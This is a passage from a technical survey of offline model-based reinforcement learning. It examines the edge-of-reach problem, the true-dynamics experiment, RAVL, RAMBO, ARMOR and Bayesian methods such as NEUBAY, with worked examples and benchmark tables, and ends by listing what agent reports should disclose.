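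$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi}\le\frac{2\lambda}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{\hat d^{\pi^*}}[u]+\gamma^H\Big(\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}\big[\hat v(\hat s_H)-V^{\hat\pi}(\hat s_H)\big]+\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[V^{\pi^*}(\hat s_H)-\hat v(\hat s_H)\big]\Big).$$

The first term is MOPO's. Inside the large brackets, overestimates by $\hat v$ matter where the learned policy's rollouts end, and underestimates matter where the comparator's rollouts end. The planner's choice of policy depends on the errors in $\hat v$, as it does on errors in the dynamics, so its rollouts tend to end where $\hat v$ is too high.

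The safest choice is $\hat v=0$, which can't overestimate anything when rewards are non-negative. It adds at most $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$ to the bound. With $\gamma=0.99$, where the largest possible value is 100, this comes to:

| Rollout length $H$ | Weight of the value at the end | Added to the bound by $\hat v=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 99 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 95 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 82 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 37 |
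| 459 | 0.01 | 1 |

An agent can therefore do without a trustworthy value head only if its rollouts last several hundred steps. Ignoring what happens after a short rollout does not solve the problem. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs a problem in which one action brings steady rewards up to the cut-off and a large penalty just after it. A learner that counts only the rewards before the cut-off picks this action, so its loss grows without limit as the penalty grows.

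Designers keep rollouts short because they distrust the model, but *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) points out that the biases of many short-horizon updates accumulate. The method in *In-Distribution Imagination for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which sets rollout length adaptively, accepted an average of only 6.2 steps for HalfCheetah, 4.8 for Hopper and 3.7 for Walker2d. With $\gamma=0.99$, at least 94% of the value at the end of rollouts of these average lengths still enters the target.

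The distrust of long rollouts may be partly misplaced. *Why long model-based rollouts are no reason for bad Q-value estimates* (2024) compares rollouts that replay a fixed list of actions with rollouts where the policy reacts to each simulated state. The modelling errors differed drastically between the two, and long rollouts with a reacting policy could give better value estimates than model-free methods.

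### States whose values are never trained

MOPO and its successors usually store every simulated step as a separate transition $(s,a,r,s')$ and train the value head on one-step targets. Each transition updates the value at $s$ using the value at $s'$. The last state of a rollout appears only as $s'$. If no other rollout passes through that state before its own last step, the value head is never trained there and its output is an extrapolation.

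Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call such states edge-of-reach. For deterministic dynamics, a state is edge-of-reach if some policy can arrive there at step $H$ of a rollout, but no policy can be there at any earlier step. (The printed definition checks steps 1 to $H-1$, but it should also include step 0, because training updates the states where rollouts start.) For random dynamics, they require only that every policy has a very small probability of being there at any earlier step. The definition depends on the recorded states and on $H$, and it doesn't mention model error.

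To see the cost, suppose that in the two-action problem $b$ always leads to the state that pays 0, so $b$ is worthless. The data contain only $a$, so the recorded states are the start and the state that pays 0.6. The agent's model is exact, even for $b$, and its rollouts last one step. When the actor tries $b$ in simulation, the rollout ends in the worthless state, where no rollout ever starts. Suppose the untrained head outputs 8 there. Then

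$$\text{target for }b=0+0.9\times8=7.2.$$

The penalty is zero because the model has no error. The agent prefers $b$ to $a$, which is worth 5.4, and loses all 5.4.

This agent passes the earlier checks on coverage, realizability and the penalty, because the comparator $a$ has a density ratio of 1, the model class contains the true dynamics and the penalty is valid. Limiting the head's output to possible values doesn't help, since 8 is below the maximum of 10, and neither does adding more records of $a$.

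Rollouts of two steps would fix this case. The agent stays in the worthless state, so the second simulated step trains that state's value towards 0.9 times its current estimate. After three such updates the estimate has fallen from 8 to 5.8, the target for $b$ is 5.2, and the agent switches to $a$. If the agent trains only the first state of each rollout, as the composite agent in the first section does, the worthless state stays untrained and only discounting lowers the target for $b$. That agent needs rollouts of four steps to reduce the target to $0.9^4\times8\approx5.2$.

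In a larger problem, longer rollouts reach new states and create new edge-of-reach states further out. An error of $\epsilon$ at the end of a rollout contributes up to $\gamma^{H-t}\epsilon$ to the value at step $t$. Those values serve as targets for other values, and the actor learns to choose the actions with the highest values.

### The true-dynamics experiment

Sims and colleagues tested this explanation by removing model error. They replaced the learned dynamics and rewards with the real simulator and kept the rest of the standard training procedure, including the short rollouts from recorded states. If model error were the main obstacle, the scores should have risen.

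With a perfect model, the penalties are zero in MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE, a later method that measures disagreement about Bellman targets. The three methods then become the same algorithm, so one set of runs represents them all. The table compares these runs with MOBILE's scores under learned dynamics and with RAVL, a remedy that Sims and colleagues propose. Scores are averages over six random seeds, and 100 corresponds to an expert.

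| Dataset | MOBILE, learned dynamics | Penalty methods, true dynamics | RAVL, learned dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
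| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

The average score of the penalty methods fell from 97 to 39. All three Walker2d agents and two of the three Hopper agents collapsed, while the agent trained on the mixed HalfCheetah data was unharmed. (The 72.2 for the medium HalfCheetah data may be a misprint. The paper gives the fall as 7%, which would mean a score of about 69, and prints the same score and spread in the next row.)

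MOPO's theorem with $u=0$ guarantees a gap of 0 to every comparator, so the collapse shows how far an implementation can depart from the theorem's algorithm. These agents had a perfect model but did not find the best policy in it.

In a related test, Sims and colleagues moved MOPO's model gradually towards the true dynamics on the medium-expert Walker2d data, tuning the penalty weight between 1 and 200. MOPO failed as its model approached the true dynamics. An agent of this kind could therefore get worse as its model improves, because the ensemble's disagreement shrinks and so does the penalty.

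Two further results support their diagnosis. Without a penalty, the value estimates under *learned* dynamics grew beyond $10^{10}$. With $\gamma=0.99$, true values of that size would need rewards of about $10^8$ per step. But the rewards agents received in the model averaged between 2 and 5 on the three datasets examined, about the same as in the real environment, so exaggerated rewards can't explain the growth.

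The second result comes from a small task where an agent moves around a plane, with exact dynamics and rollouts of 10 steps instead of the full 30. Performance rose at first, but then the agent began to aim for states whose values it had never trained. After about 160 rounds it was reaching them regularly, and it eventually ignored the reward. Sims and colleagues then repeated the training with correct values inserted only at these edge-of-reach states. The agent succeeded, even though the corrected states made up just 0.4% of those met in training. This is the most direct evidence for the mechanism, since nothing else changed.

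Existing penalties may work mainly by suppressing edge-of-reach values, but this is less certain. Sims and colleagues argue that they do, because model uncertainty and untrained values both tend to grow with distance from the data. MOPO's penalty correlated modestly with the disagreement of a value ensemble, at 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three datasets. The experiment also doesn't test COMBO, whose pessimism doesn't depend on model error and so would remain under the true dynamics.

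### RAVL and its limits

RAVL, short for Reach-Aware Value Learning, drops the dynamics penalty and trains an ensemble of value networks. Every network's target uses the lowest estimate in the ensemble:

$$Q_i(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\min_{j}Q_j\big(s',\pi(s')\big).$$

The networks nearly agree where training has fixed the values, so taking their minimum changes little. They should disagree at edge-of-reach states, so the minimum tends to be low there. RAVL adds a term to the loss to encourage diversity among the networks, and it uses ten networks on every dataset except one, which needed 30. In the toy task, the ensemble's variance was clearly higher at edge-of-reach states, and RAVL did about as well as inserting the correct values.

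In the two-action example, the agent avoids $b$ if even one of the ten networks outputs less than 6 at the worthless state, because that brings the target for $b$ below 5.4. If all ten output more than 6, the agent still chooses $b$. There is no proof that RAVL's minimum lies below the true value. RAVL also uses shared targets, and Ghasemipour and colleagues showed that these can turn a value ensemble's penalty into a bonus.

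The average score of 96 under the true dynamics is strong evidence that the value targets caused the collapse. It is weaker evidence that RAVL works without tuning, because Sims and colleagues chose RAVL's diversity weight for the true dynamics from four values. On image-based tasks, RAVL averaged 37.6 and the method it builds on averaged 35.5, but this difference is well within the spread between runs. RAVL also kept a dynamics penalty on these tasks.

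Sims and colleagues say that the models for these benchmarks are highly accurate, which is why edge-of-reach errors dominate. When the model is poor, model errors and edge-of-reach errors occur together, and how to balance the two kinds of pessimism is an open question. RAVL alone wouldn't have helped in the original two-action problem, where the model overestimates $b$'s success rate but the values of the states $b$ leads to are correct.

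No one seems to have published a rerun of the true-dynamics experiment or an objection to it. The closest independent support comes from Ni and colleagues, who extend the error-propagation argument to Bayesian agents. In their experiments with learned models and no penalty, cutting rollouts short at a stricter uncertainty threshold lowered the average score on twelve robot datasets from 80.1 to 22.5, and the value estimates rose far above the returns the agents achieved. They also suggest that MOReL could use rollouts of up to 500 steps because its halting state has a fixed low value, so the agent never bootstraps from untrained estimates in regions where the model is too uncertain.

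### Testing a value head

The value head is easier to test than the dynamics head because the designer can generate the correct answer with the learned model. The designer can run the current policy in that model for a long time from each state where a training rollout ends, then compare the average discounted return with the head's output. With $\gamma=0.9$, 66 steps are again enough to come within 0.01 of the policy's value in the model. Any larger difference, beyond the noise in the average, is the head's error, even if the model is wrong about the real world. In the example with the worthless state, the long rollout returns 0 and the head outputs 8.

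A comparison at recorded states would check the values that training updates most often and could miss the few that it never updates. The bound with $\hat v$ requires the average overestimate at the ends of the *learned* policy's rollouts, so the designer has to test the states where the final policy's rollouts end.

A similar test can detect a failure of completeness. It uses the model to back up the current value head, averaging over many simulated next states, and trains a fresh copy of the head on the results until the copy stops improving. If a substantial error remains at pairs with plenty of training examples, the head can't represent its own targets, or the optimiser can't find the weights that do. With recorded data alone, randomness in the next state would hide this error, but a model can supply as many next states as necessary. The test covers only the functions that training visits,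 which is less than Bellman completeness requires, but those are the functions whose errors enter the agent's targets.

When a simulator of the real environment is available, the designer can repeat the test by Sims and colleagues, replacing the learned model with the true dynamics and removing the penalty. If the agent then does worse, its earlier success depended on the penalty masking errors in the value head, and a bound on the dynamics error doesn't explain that success.

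## Checking the optimiser and the choice of settings

CPPO's theorem applies to the policy that exactly solves its max-min problem. A deep agent instead returns the policy it has when training stops, which also depends on the settings someone chose. The guarantee can therefore fail even when the data, the model class and the value head are all adequate.

### Why the worst model is hard to find

Computing a policy's value in a given model is routine, but finding the model in the version space that gives the lowest value can be hard even for a single policy, as a small example shows.

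Suppose the dynamics depend on 100 yes-or-no unknowns. The class then has about $10^{30}$ models but a log-size of only 69, so it needs little data. The start state leads at random to one of many intermediate states. Each intermediate state has three conditions, such as "unknown 4 is yes" or "unknown 9 is no". If none of them holds, it leads to a state that gives reward 1 at every step. Otherwise, it leads to a state that gives reward 0. The data include no transitions from the intermediate states, so every model stays in the version space.

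With $\gamma=0.9$, a policy's value in any of these models is 8.1 times the share of intermediate states with no condition satisfied. The lowest value is 0 exactly when some setting of the unknowns satisfies at least one condition on every list. Deciding whether such a setting exists is 3-SAT, which no known algorithm solves quickly in all cases. A fast method for finding the lowest value in general model classes would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, but this doesn't show that the search is hard for a typical robot.

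Penalty methods such as VI-LCB avoid this problem because they bound the error at each state-action pair separately, so a planner can handle one pair at a time. CPPO's constraint is an average over the dataset, so using more of the tolerance at one pair leaves less for the others, and the planner has to handle all pairs together.

### How an inexact solution enters the bound

Let $\hat V^\pi$ be the exact minimum, and suppose the search stops at another model in the version space, with value $\tilde V^\pi$. If it stops $\epsilon_{\text{in}}$ above the minimum for the learned policy, then

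$$\tilde V^{\hat\pi}=\hat V^{\hat\pi}+\epsilon_{\text{in}}\le V^{\hat\pi}_{P^\star}+\epsilon_{\text{in}},$$

so the supposed lower bound can exceed the true value by up to $\epsilon_{\text{in}}$. If the learned policy's score is $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$ below the highest score of any policy, then

$$\tilde V^{\pi^*}-\tilde V^{\hat\pi}\le\epsilon_{\text{out}}.$$

Splitting the gap into three differences as before gives

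$$V^{\pi^*}_{P^\star}-V^{\hat\pi}_{P^\star}\le\big(V^{\pi^*}_{P^\star}-\hat V^{\pi^*}\big)+\epsilon_{\text{in}}+\epsilon_{\text{out}}.$$

If the search misses the comparator's worst model, this does no harm, because it only raises the comparator's score. But the planner picks the policy with the highest score, so it tends to pick one whose worst model the search missed.

In the two-action problem, CPPO's version space contains success rates for $b$ from 0.2 to 0.9. If the search starts at the best fit of 0.8 and stops at 0.7 instead of reaching 0.2, the estimated value of $b$ is 6.3 instead of 1.8. The agent then chooses $b$ over $a$ and loses 1.8, while the bound allows a loss of $\epsilon_{\text{in}}=6.3-1.8=4.5$. If the search is exact but the actor keeps choosing $b$, $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$ is $5.4-1.8=3.6$ and the loss is again 1.8.

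A designer can test for both errors by freezing the final policy and looking for better solutions. If restarting the search from different models finds a plausible model in which the policy has a lower value, the difference is a lower bound on $\epsilon_{\text{in}}$. If another policy, such as an imitation of the data collector, scores higher than the learned one, the difference in scores is a lower bound on $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$. Finding nothing is weaker evidence, since the search may have missed the same models every time.

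### RAMBO: training the model against the policy

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, turn CPPO's problem into a deep-learning algorithm. They replace the constraint with a fixed weight $\lambda$ and train the model's parameters $\phi$ to minimise

$$\lambda V_\phi^\pi-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ln P_\phi(s_i',r_i|s_i,a_i).$$

The second term keeps the model close to the data, and the first makes the current policy look bad. The gradient of the first term is

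$$\nabla_\phi V_\phi^\pi=\frac1{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E\Big[\big(r+\gamma V_\phi^\pi(s')-Q_\phi^\pi(s,a)\big)\nabla_\phi\ln P_\phi(s',r|s,a)\Big],$$

where the expectation is over the state-action pairs that the policy visits in the model and the outcomes that the model predicts there. Descending this gradient makes better-than-expected outcomes less likely and worse ones more likely.

RAMBO first fits an ensemble of seven networks by maximum likelihood and keeps the best five. In each of its 2,000 iterations, it simulates short rollouts from recorded states, updates the actor and value head 1,000 times, and then makes 1,000 adversarial updates to the model. The adversarial updates use the value head's estimates, so errors in those estimates also misdirect the search for the worst model.

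The adversary helps, since removing it ($\lambda=0$) while keeping the same rollout lengths lowered the total score on twelve robot datasets from 826 to 694. But the CPPO theorem that Rigter and colleagues cite is for the constrained problem, and their algorithm solves a different one.

The two-action problem shows the difference. Suppose the policy picks $b$ with probability $p$, and the model gives $b$ a success rate of $q$. Leaving out a constant, the model minimises

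$$9\lambda pq-\frac{4\ln q+\ln(1-q)}{1{,}005}.$$

With $\lambda=0.001$ and a policy that always picks $b$, the model's objective has its minimum at $q\approx0.38$. This makes $b$ worth 3.4, so the agent switches to $a$. Once the policy no longer picks $b$, lowering $q$ no longer reduces the objective. The model therefore returns to the best fit of $q=0.8$, the estimated value of $b$ rises to 7.2, and the agent switches back to $b$. If the model and the policy take turns training fully, this cycle repeats forever.

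Smaller steps can settle at a mixture that picks $b$ about 46% of the time, where $q$ is 0.6 and the two actions look equally good. This loses about 0.83 on average. The mixture is the exact solution of the weighted problem, so a better optimiser wouldn't remove the loss. (RAMBO normalises the terms in its gradient, so the weights here aren't comparable to its own.)

A fixed weight also keeps the same level of pessimism as the dataset grows. Suppose $b$ really succeeds 80% of the time and there are a hundred times as many records in the same proportions. The average log-likelihood hasn't changed, so the agent still picks $b$ only 46% of the time. CPPO's tolerance is a hundred times smaller, which excludes every success rate except 0.8, so CPPO always picks $b$. Near the best fit, the loss in log-likelihood grows with the square of $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ would have to shrink roughly like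 $1/\sqrt n$ to match a tolerance proportional to $1/n$.

### What is known about convergence

Rigter and colleagues prove the gradient formula but do not prove that the alternation converges. They tested three settings on each of 18 datasets, and the value function diverged in three of these 54 cases. In eight more, the average $Q$ plus its variance over the last 100 iterations exceeded a million, compared with a few hundred in most of the stable robot runs.

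Penalising the reward removes the inner minimisation over models and leaves an ordinary planning problem. Value iteration is guaranteed to converge when there are few states, but that guarantee no longer holds with neural networks, and gradient steps on the actor may end at a local maximum.

Pessimism can itself create local maxima. In a one-step test by Rigter and colleagues, the data covered four narrow ranges of a continuous action, and the best two had average rewards of 1.5 and 1.25. COMBO lowers the value head's estimates outside the data, which produced a separate peak in those estimates at each range. In the run they illustrate, COMBO's actor stopped at the peak for the range with the 1.25 average. Over 20 seeds, COMBO's average reward was 1.41 and RAMBO's was 1.49. Rigter and colleagues attribute the difference to RAMBO introducing its pessimism gradually.

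Other methods replace the worst case with an average over models. Because the max-min step takes so much computation, Uehara and Sun also propose an algorithm that draws a model from the posterior distribution in each round and shifts the policy slightly towards actions that do well in that model. The algorithm needs a way to compute and sample the posterior, and its guarantee holds only on average over the prior.

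*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* describes a method that alternates between reweighting a set of models and updating the policy. It claims that the method converges if both stages are solved exactly and a stability condition holds. For a neural policy, it proves that, under further conditions, a small enough exact step improves the return while the weights on the models stay fixed. Reweighting the models afterwards can undo the improvement. Even if the method converges, the policy's average value over the models isn't a lower bound on its true value.

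### Setting the level of pessimism

The theorem sets CPPO's tolerance before training, based on the log-size of the model class and the number of records. For a large network, that tolerance makes the agent too cautious, so designers tune other settings instead, mainly the multiplier on the penalty or adversary, the rollout length, and the share of recorded data in each training batch.

These settings interact, so a designer who changes one may have to tune the others again. For example, RAMBO uses rollouts of two or five steps, whereas Ni and colleagues, who use no penalty, routinely need 64 to 512 steps.

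Most designers choose settings by running the trained policies in the true environment. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, find that many offline papers implicitly do this, often without stating how many online evaluations they used. Two methods' scores may then differ only because one team tried more settings. They also point out that earlier model-based methods took the rule for when an episode ends directly from the target environment. For robots that must not fall, this rule gives the agent valuable information that it didn't learn from the data.

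They address this by counting the online evaluations. They train 20 policies with settings drawn from a fixed range, repeatedly sample eight of them, and simulate a tuning procedure that receives one episode's return at a time. This gives a curve of performance against the number of episodes used. They report that an earlier study of this kind, by Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, concluded that imitating the data collector beat every offline method in the comparison.

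Online selection can have its own guarantee, but it takes many episodes. If returns lie between 0 and 10, Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 960 episodes of each of three candidates are enough to pick one whose expected return is within 1 of the best, with 95% confidence. This guarantee comes from testing in the real environment, so it doesn't show whether the pessimism was valid. Online tuning chose $\lambda=0$ for RAMBO on eight of the 18 datasets, so the agents behind those reported scores had no adversary (on one of the eight, all settings scored zero).

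### Choosing from the data alone

Rigter and colleagues also tried choosing among RAMBO's three settings without using the environment. They picked the setting with the lowest sum of the average $Q$ at the end of training and the variance of that average over the last 100 iterations, then retrained with five new random seeds. The total score fell 5% on the twelve robot datasets, from 826 to 786, and 44% on six maze datasets, from 67 to 38.

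The average score fell only on the datasets where the two procedures chose different settings, so new seeds alone don't explain the drop. On those eight datasets it fell from 44.1 with online tuning to 35.1 with the offline rule, while on the other ten it was 54.0 and 54.3. Some of the drop may still be luck, because the online-tuning score was the best of three results on the same seeds used to choose the setting. The offline rule also relied on some online experience, since the team had picked the three candidate settings partly based on what had worked well.

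An agent's own value estimates are a poor basis for comparing levels of pessimism. In the two-action problem, the planner without a penalty predicts 7.2 and the one with Hoeffding penalties predicts 5.2, so choosing the higher prediction selects the planner that makes the mistake. Choosing the lower one works here, but it would also favour a penalty so large that every policy looks worthless. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which studies how long buses should wait at stops, nevertheless uses the average value estimate from the final training epoch to choose among policies, and then checks all of them in 100 simulated episodes each.

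Supervised learning has a much better test. As Jiang and Xie explain, a fixed classifier's error rate on held-out examples is close to its true error rate. With 10,000 examples, the two differ by at most 1.4 percentage points with 95% confidence. The equivalent for policies is off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's value from data that another policy collected. The simplest version, importance weighting, is practical over many steps only when the candidate policy stays close to the policy that collected the data. For instance, if no action is more than 1.05 times as likely under the candidate as under the other policy, the weights over 20 steps stay below 2.7.

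Methods that fit a value function avoid these weights but have their own settings. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* criticises an earlier study that ranked policies by fitted Q-evaluation. That study's estimates were far too high in several domains, and its evaluator needed online tuning. The newer paper proposes a signal computed only from the data and tied to the expected loss. Choosing the evaluator is now a research topic itself, studied in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) and *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026).

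With a valid lower bound, the designer can use that same bound to score all candidate policies, whatever settings produced them. In the two-action problem, the Hoeffding bound ranks $a$ above $b$, so the designer chooses $a$ even if an unpenalised agent proposed $b$. If the bound holds for all policies at once, the selection needs no held-out data. The designer still has to prove the bound, but only once instead of for every setting.

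### What a report on an agent should disclose

To judge whether a guarantee applies, a reader needs to know how the designers arrived at the final agent:

- **How they set the level of pessimism.** The report should list every setting they tried, including those they abandoned, and the rule that chose between them. It should also give the number of episodes run in the true environment or a simulator of it. If the level came from theory, the report should state the log-size and the constants.
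- **What they knew beyond the data.** Examples are a termination rule copied from the environment, or a range of settings that had worked on similar tasks.
- **Which data they held out.** A set that has already served to stop training, choose ensemble members or tune the multiplier is no longer an independent test of the penalty. The designers should name the trajectories used for each purpose.
- **How they searched for the worst case.** The report should give the number of restarts, the lowest value found for the final policy, and how well that model fits the data compared with the best fit. For a penalty method, it should give the formula and the multiplier instead. In both cases, it should compare the final policy's pessimistic score with those of other training runs and of an imitation of the data collector.

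## What can be claimed when an assumption fails

If an agent fails a check, its policy is no longer guaranteed to be nearly as good as every well-covered comparator. Its designer may still be able to claim a weaker guarantee, often by changing what the learner maximises.

### No worse than a policy already in use

Many places that might use offline reinforcement learning already have a policy, such as a hospital's protocol or a hand-written controller. Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, make this reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ part of the objective. Their method, ARMOR, chooses

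$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal M_D}\big(V_P^\pi-V_P^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big).$$

CPPO scores a policy by its lowest plausible value, whereas ARMOR scores it by its smallest margin over the reference policy, evaluating both policies in the same model. Bhardwaj and colleagues take this idea, called relative pessimism, from earlier work on value-based methods. Their models also include a learned reward, which the formula omits.

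The proof that the learned policy is no worse than the reference has two steps. First, the reference's margin over itself is 0 in every model, so its score is 0, and the learned policy, which has the highest score, must score at least 0. Second, if the version space contains the true model, the learned policy's true margin is at least its score, and therefore at least 0.

This argument doesn't depend on coverage, so the claim holds even if the reference policy takes actions that never appear in the data. Any tolerance works if it is large enough to keep the true model among the candidates. The policy optimiser doesn't have to find the maximum, because any policy with a non-negative score is safe. However, the search for the worst model does have to succeed, and Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that a weak adversary breaks the guarantee.

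The claim still needs realizability. In the earlier case, $b$ succeeds 1% of the time, but the only model left in the version space predicts 70%. With $a$ as the reference, $b$ scores $6.3-5.4=0.9$, so ARMOR replaces $a$ with $b$ and does 5.31 worse than the reference.

If the model class is only slightly wrong, the learned policy can fall only slightly below the reference policy. Bhardwaj and colleagues sketch this result but suspect that a small total variation error is not enough, because log-likelihoods are unbounded. They suggest requiring that some model in the class have log-probabilities within $\varepsilon$ of the true ones for every transition. If the version space keeps that model, applying the simulation lemma to both policies limits how far the learned policy can fall below the reference. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the limit is about 0.9, out of a maximum return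 of 10.

**The choice of reference.** In the original two-action problem, CPPO's version space contains success rates for $b$ from 0.2 to 0.9. ARMOR keeps whichever action is the reference. If that is $b$, it does so because switching to $a$ could lose $8.1-5.4=2.7$. Its guarantee still holds, but its policy is then worth 1.8 less than CPPO's. ARMOR would switch to $a$ only once the data had ruled out every success rate of 0.6 or more for $b$, which would take about 75 tries of $b$ with 40% successes.

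Bhardwaj and colleagues' bound against other comparators shows the same dependence on the reference. With a tolerance of the right size,

$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi}\lesssim\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(\sqrt{C_{\pi^*}}+\sqrt{C_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|\mathcal M|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where the coverage coefficients now include reward errors. If the reference is the policy that collected the data, its coefficient is 1 and the bound matches CPPO's up to constants.

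ARMOR can't guarantee an improvement on a reference policy that is the best policy in at least one plausible model, because no other policy beats it in that model and so none can have a positive score. This is why ARMOR kept $b$, which is the best choice if the success rate is 0.8. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that ARMOR also can't guarantee an improvement on CPPO's policy or on its own output, so running it repeatedly gains nothing.

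Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the improvement claim on 14 D4RL datasets. Their reference policy imitated expert data, and they chose datasets for which it would take actions outside those datasets. On 12 of the datasets, the reference policy did better than ARMOR did from the data alone. When ARMOR had access to the reference policy, it did no worse than that policy on any of the 14 and clearly better on five.

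"No worse" here means that the confidence intervals overlapped, which is a lenient test. The learned policy also added a correction to the reference's action, which made it easy to stay close to the reference. In separate runs without an outside reference, Bhardwaj and colleagues removed the adversarial training of the model. The score barely changed on the medium Hopper data (from 101.4 to 100.4) but fell from 97.1 to 82.7 on the medium-replay data. A high score is therefore not evidence that the adversary found the worst model.

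### Good on average over the prior

Uehara and Sun's posterior-sampling method needs neither a penalty nor a search for the worst model. Their theorem bounds the average gap over environments drawn from the prior and the datasets those environments would produce. Like CPPO's theorem, it requires only partial coverage. But it gives no guarantee for any particular environment, and it replaces realizability with the stronger assumption that the true dynamics are drawn from the prior.

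The two-action problem shows why a planner needs no penalty when its prior is right. If the prior makes every success rate for $b$ equally likely, the average rate after $k$ successes in five tries is $(k+1)/7$. A planner that uses this average picks $b$ after four or five successes, when it values $b$ at 6.4 or 7.7 respectively. It earns 5.96 on average over environments drawn from the prior. The pessimistic planner with Hoeffding penalties always picks $a$ and earns 5.4.

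When the Bayesian planner picks $b$, it predicts and receives 7.07 on average. Choosing the highest estimate doesn't introduce an upward bias, because the prior has already reduced a lucky estimate of 4/5 to 5/7. But if the true rate is fixed at 0.4, the Bayesian planner makes the same mistake as the best-estimate planner in 8.7% of datasets.

The loss from that mistake, averaged over datasets, is 0.16. Across all success rates, the average loss is at most about 0.50, reached near a rate of 0.76, where $b$ is better but the averaging planner still picks $a$ in about a third of datasets. The pessimistic planner loses 3.6 if $b$ always succeeds. Averaging seems better here, but only because the prior is reasonable. With a prior equivalent to 20 earlier successes, the averaging planner would choose $b$ even after five failures in five tries. A deep agent's prior is harder to examine, because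 it depends on the network's architecture, initial weights and training procedure.

Two methods from 2026 use ensembles in place of an exact posterior. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* weights each model by

$$\exp(-\beta\times\text{average squared Bellman error}),$$

where the error measures how far the current value head is from satisfying the Bellman equation in that model. The method subtracts no uncertainty penalty, but it does penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy. The paper proves that, for fixed weights, the best policy for this regularised objective exists and has a simple form. This doesn't bound the gap in the true environment.

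The weighting can also reinforce a mistake. Suppose the value head overestimates $b$ at 7.2, and one model gives $b$ a success rate of 0.8 while another gives the correct 0.4. The first model matches the head's estimate exactly, while the second has a squared error of $3.6^2\approx13$. With $\beta=1$ and only $b$ in the batch, the first model, which is wrong, gets more than 99.999% of the weight.

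Lin and colleagues favour the models with the lowest values and call this a pessimistic variant of Thompson sampling, which ordinarily draws a model from the posterior and acts as if it were true. Keeping more of the sampled models raises the value estimates, and sampling a larger ensemble lowers them on average, so a designer can choose a level of pessimism between the average and the worst case.

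The ensemble's lower bound on return has a much weaker guarantee when the ensemble may lack the true dynamics. If this happens with probability $\delta$, and the ensemble's error is then at most $d$ in total variation, the average overestimate is guaranteed only to be at most $2\delta\gamma^2d/(1-\gamma)^3$ plus a term for the number of models kept. With $\gamma=0.9$, $\delta=0.05$ and $d=0.1$, the first term alone is 8.1, while the maximum return is 10. Trained networks almost never equal the true dynamics, so for them $\delta$ is close to 1.

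### Dropping the penalty

Ni and colleagues' agent, NEUBAY (for "neutral Bayesian"), uses no penalty and no fixed limit on rollout length. They motivate it with the 100-round example from the first section, a two-armed bandit whose data cover only one arm, with an average reward of 0.5. Disagreement within their trained ensemble was about ten times as large on the unseen arm as on the known one, so a large enough penalty rules out the unseen arm. The agent without a penalty got slightly less reward than the penalised agent when the unseen arm was worse, and much more when it was better.

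To learn from what each arm pays, the policy must depend on the history, because the current state alone doesn't show which model is correct. NEUBAY's training has four steps:

1. Train 100 models of the dynamics and rewards, which stand in for the posterior.
2. Draw a recorded state together with its history, and pick one model for the whole rollout. Many earlier agents switch models at every step, which would leave the policy nothing consistent to infer.
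3. Simulate until the episode ends or the models' disagreement exceeds a threshold. The default threshold is the largest disagreement at any recorded state-action pair.
4. Train an actor and a value network with long-term memory on a mixture of recorded and simulated experience.

The dynamics models use layer normalisation, which rescales their hidden features to a fixed length. This limits how far a prediction can move the state in one step, so simulated states can't drift away exponentially, although the predictions can still be wrong.

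MOReL gives its halting state a fixed low value. NEUBAY instead uses the value head's estimate at the point where it stops, so it has no lower bound on the policy's value. Ni and colleagues do prove that Bayes-optimal policies beat worst-case ones by a definite margin on skewed data like the bandit's, but NEUBAY only approximates a Bayes-optimal policy.

On the twelve D4RL locomotion datasets, NEUBAY averages 80.1, compared with 83.6 for VIPO, the best conservative method in the comparison. The table shows how changing one setting affects NEUBAY's average. The cut-off is a quantile of the disagreement at recorded pairs, so a cut-off of 0.9 stops a rollout as soon as disagreement exceeds that of 90% of those pairs.

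| Setting | Values tried | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off quantile | 1, 0.999, 0.99, 0.9 | 80.1, 69.6, 45.1, 22.5 |
| Penalty weight | 0, 0.04, 0.2, 1, 5 | 80.1, 79.8, 80.4, 73.1, 57.4 |
| Number of models | 100, 20, 5 | 80.1, 71.6, 65.9 |
| Input to the agent | Whole history, current state only | 80.1, 75.8 |

The strictest cut-off is the most harmful because short rollouts rely on the value head, which may be untrained at edge-of-reach states. A mild penalty makes almost no difference on average but has large effects on individual datasets. Adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8 on the medium Hopper data and from 24.5 to 48.2 on the random Hopper data.

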